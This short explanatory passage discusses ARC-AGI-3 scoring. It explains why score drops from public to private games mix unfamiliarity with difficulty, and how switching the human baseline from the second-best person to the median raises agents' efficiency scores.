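*ARC-AGI-3* describes its private games as intentionally out of distribution relative to the 25 public ones, and as significantly harder for both people and AI. Dividing by human action counts corrects for levels that take longer, but not for rules that are harder to discover if that difficulty affects agents more than people. A fall in scores from public to private games therefore still combines the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

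ARC-AGI-3 has changed the human baseline it uses to score agents. The baseline was originally the second-best person on each level, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave too much weight to lucky choices, so the median person replaced it. If the second-best person needed 20 actions and the median person 30, an agent that needs 40 would have scored 25 percent under the old rule and scores 56 percent under the new one.
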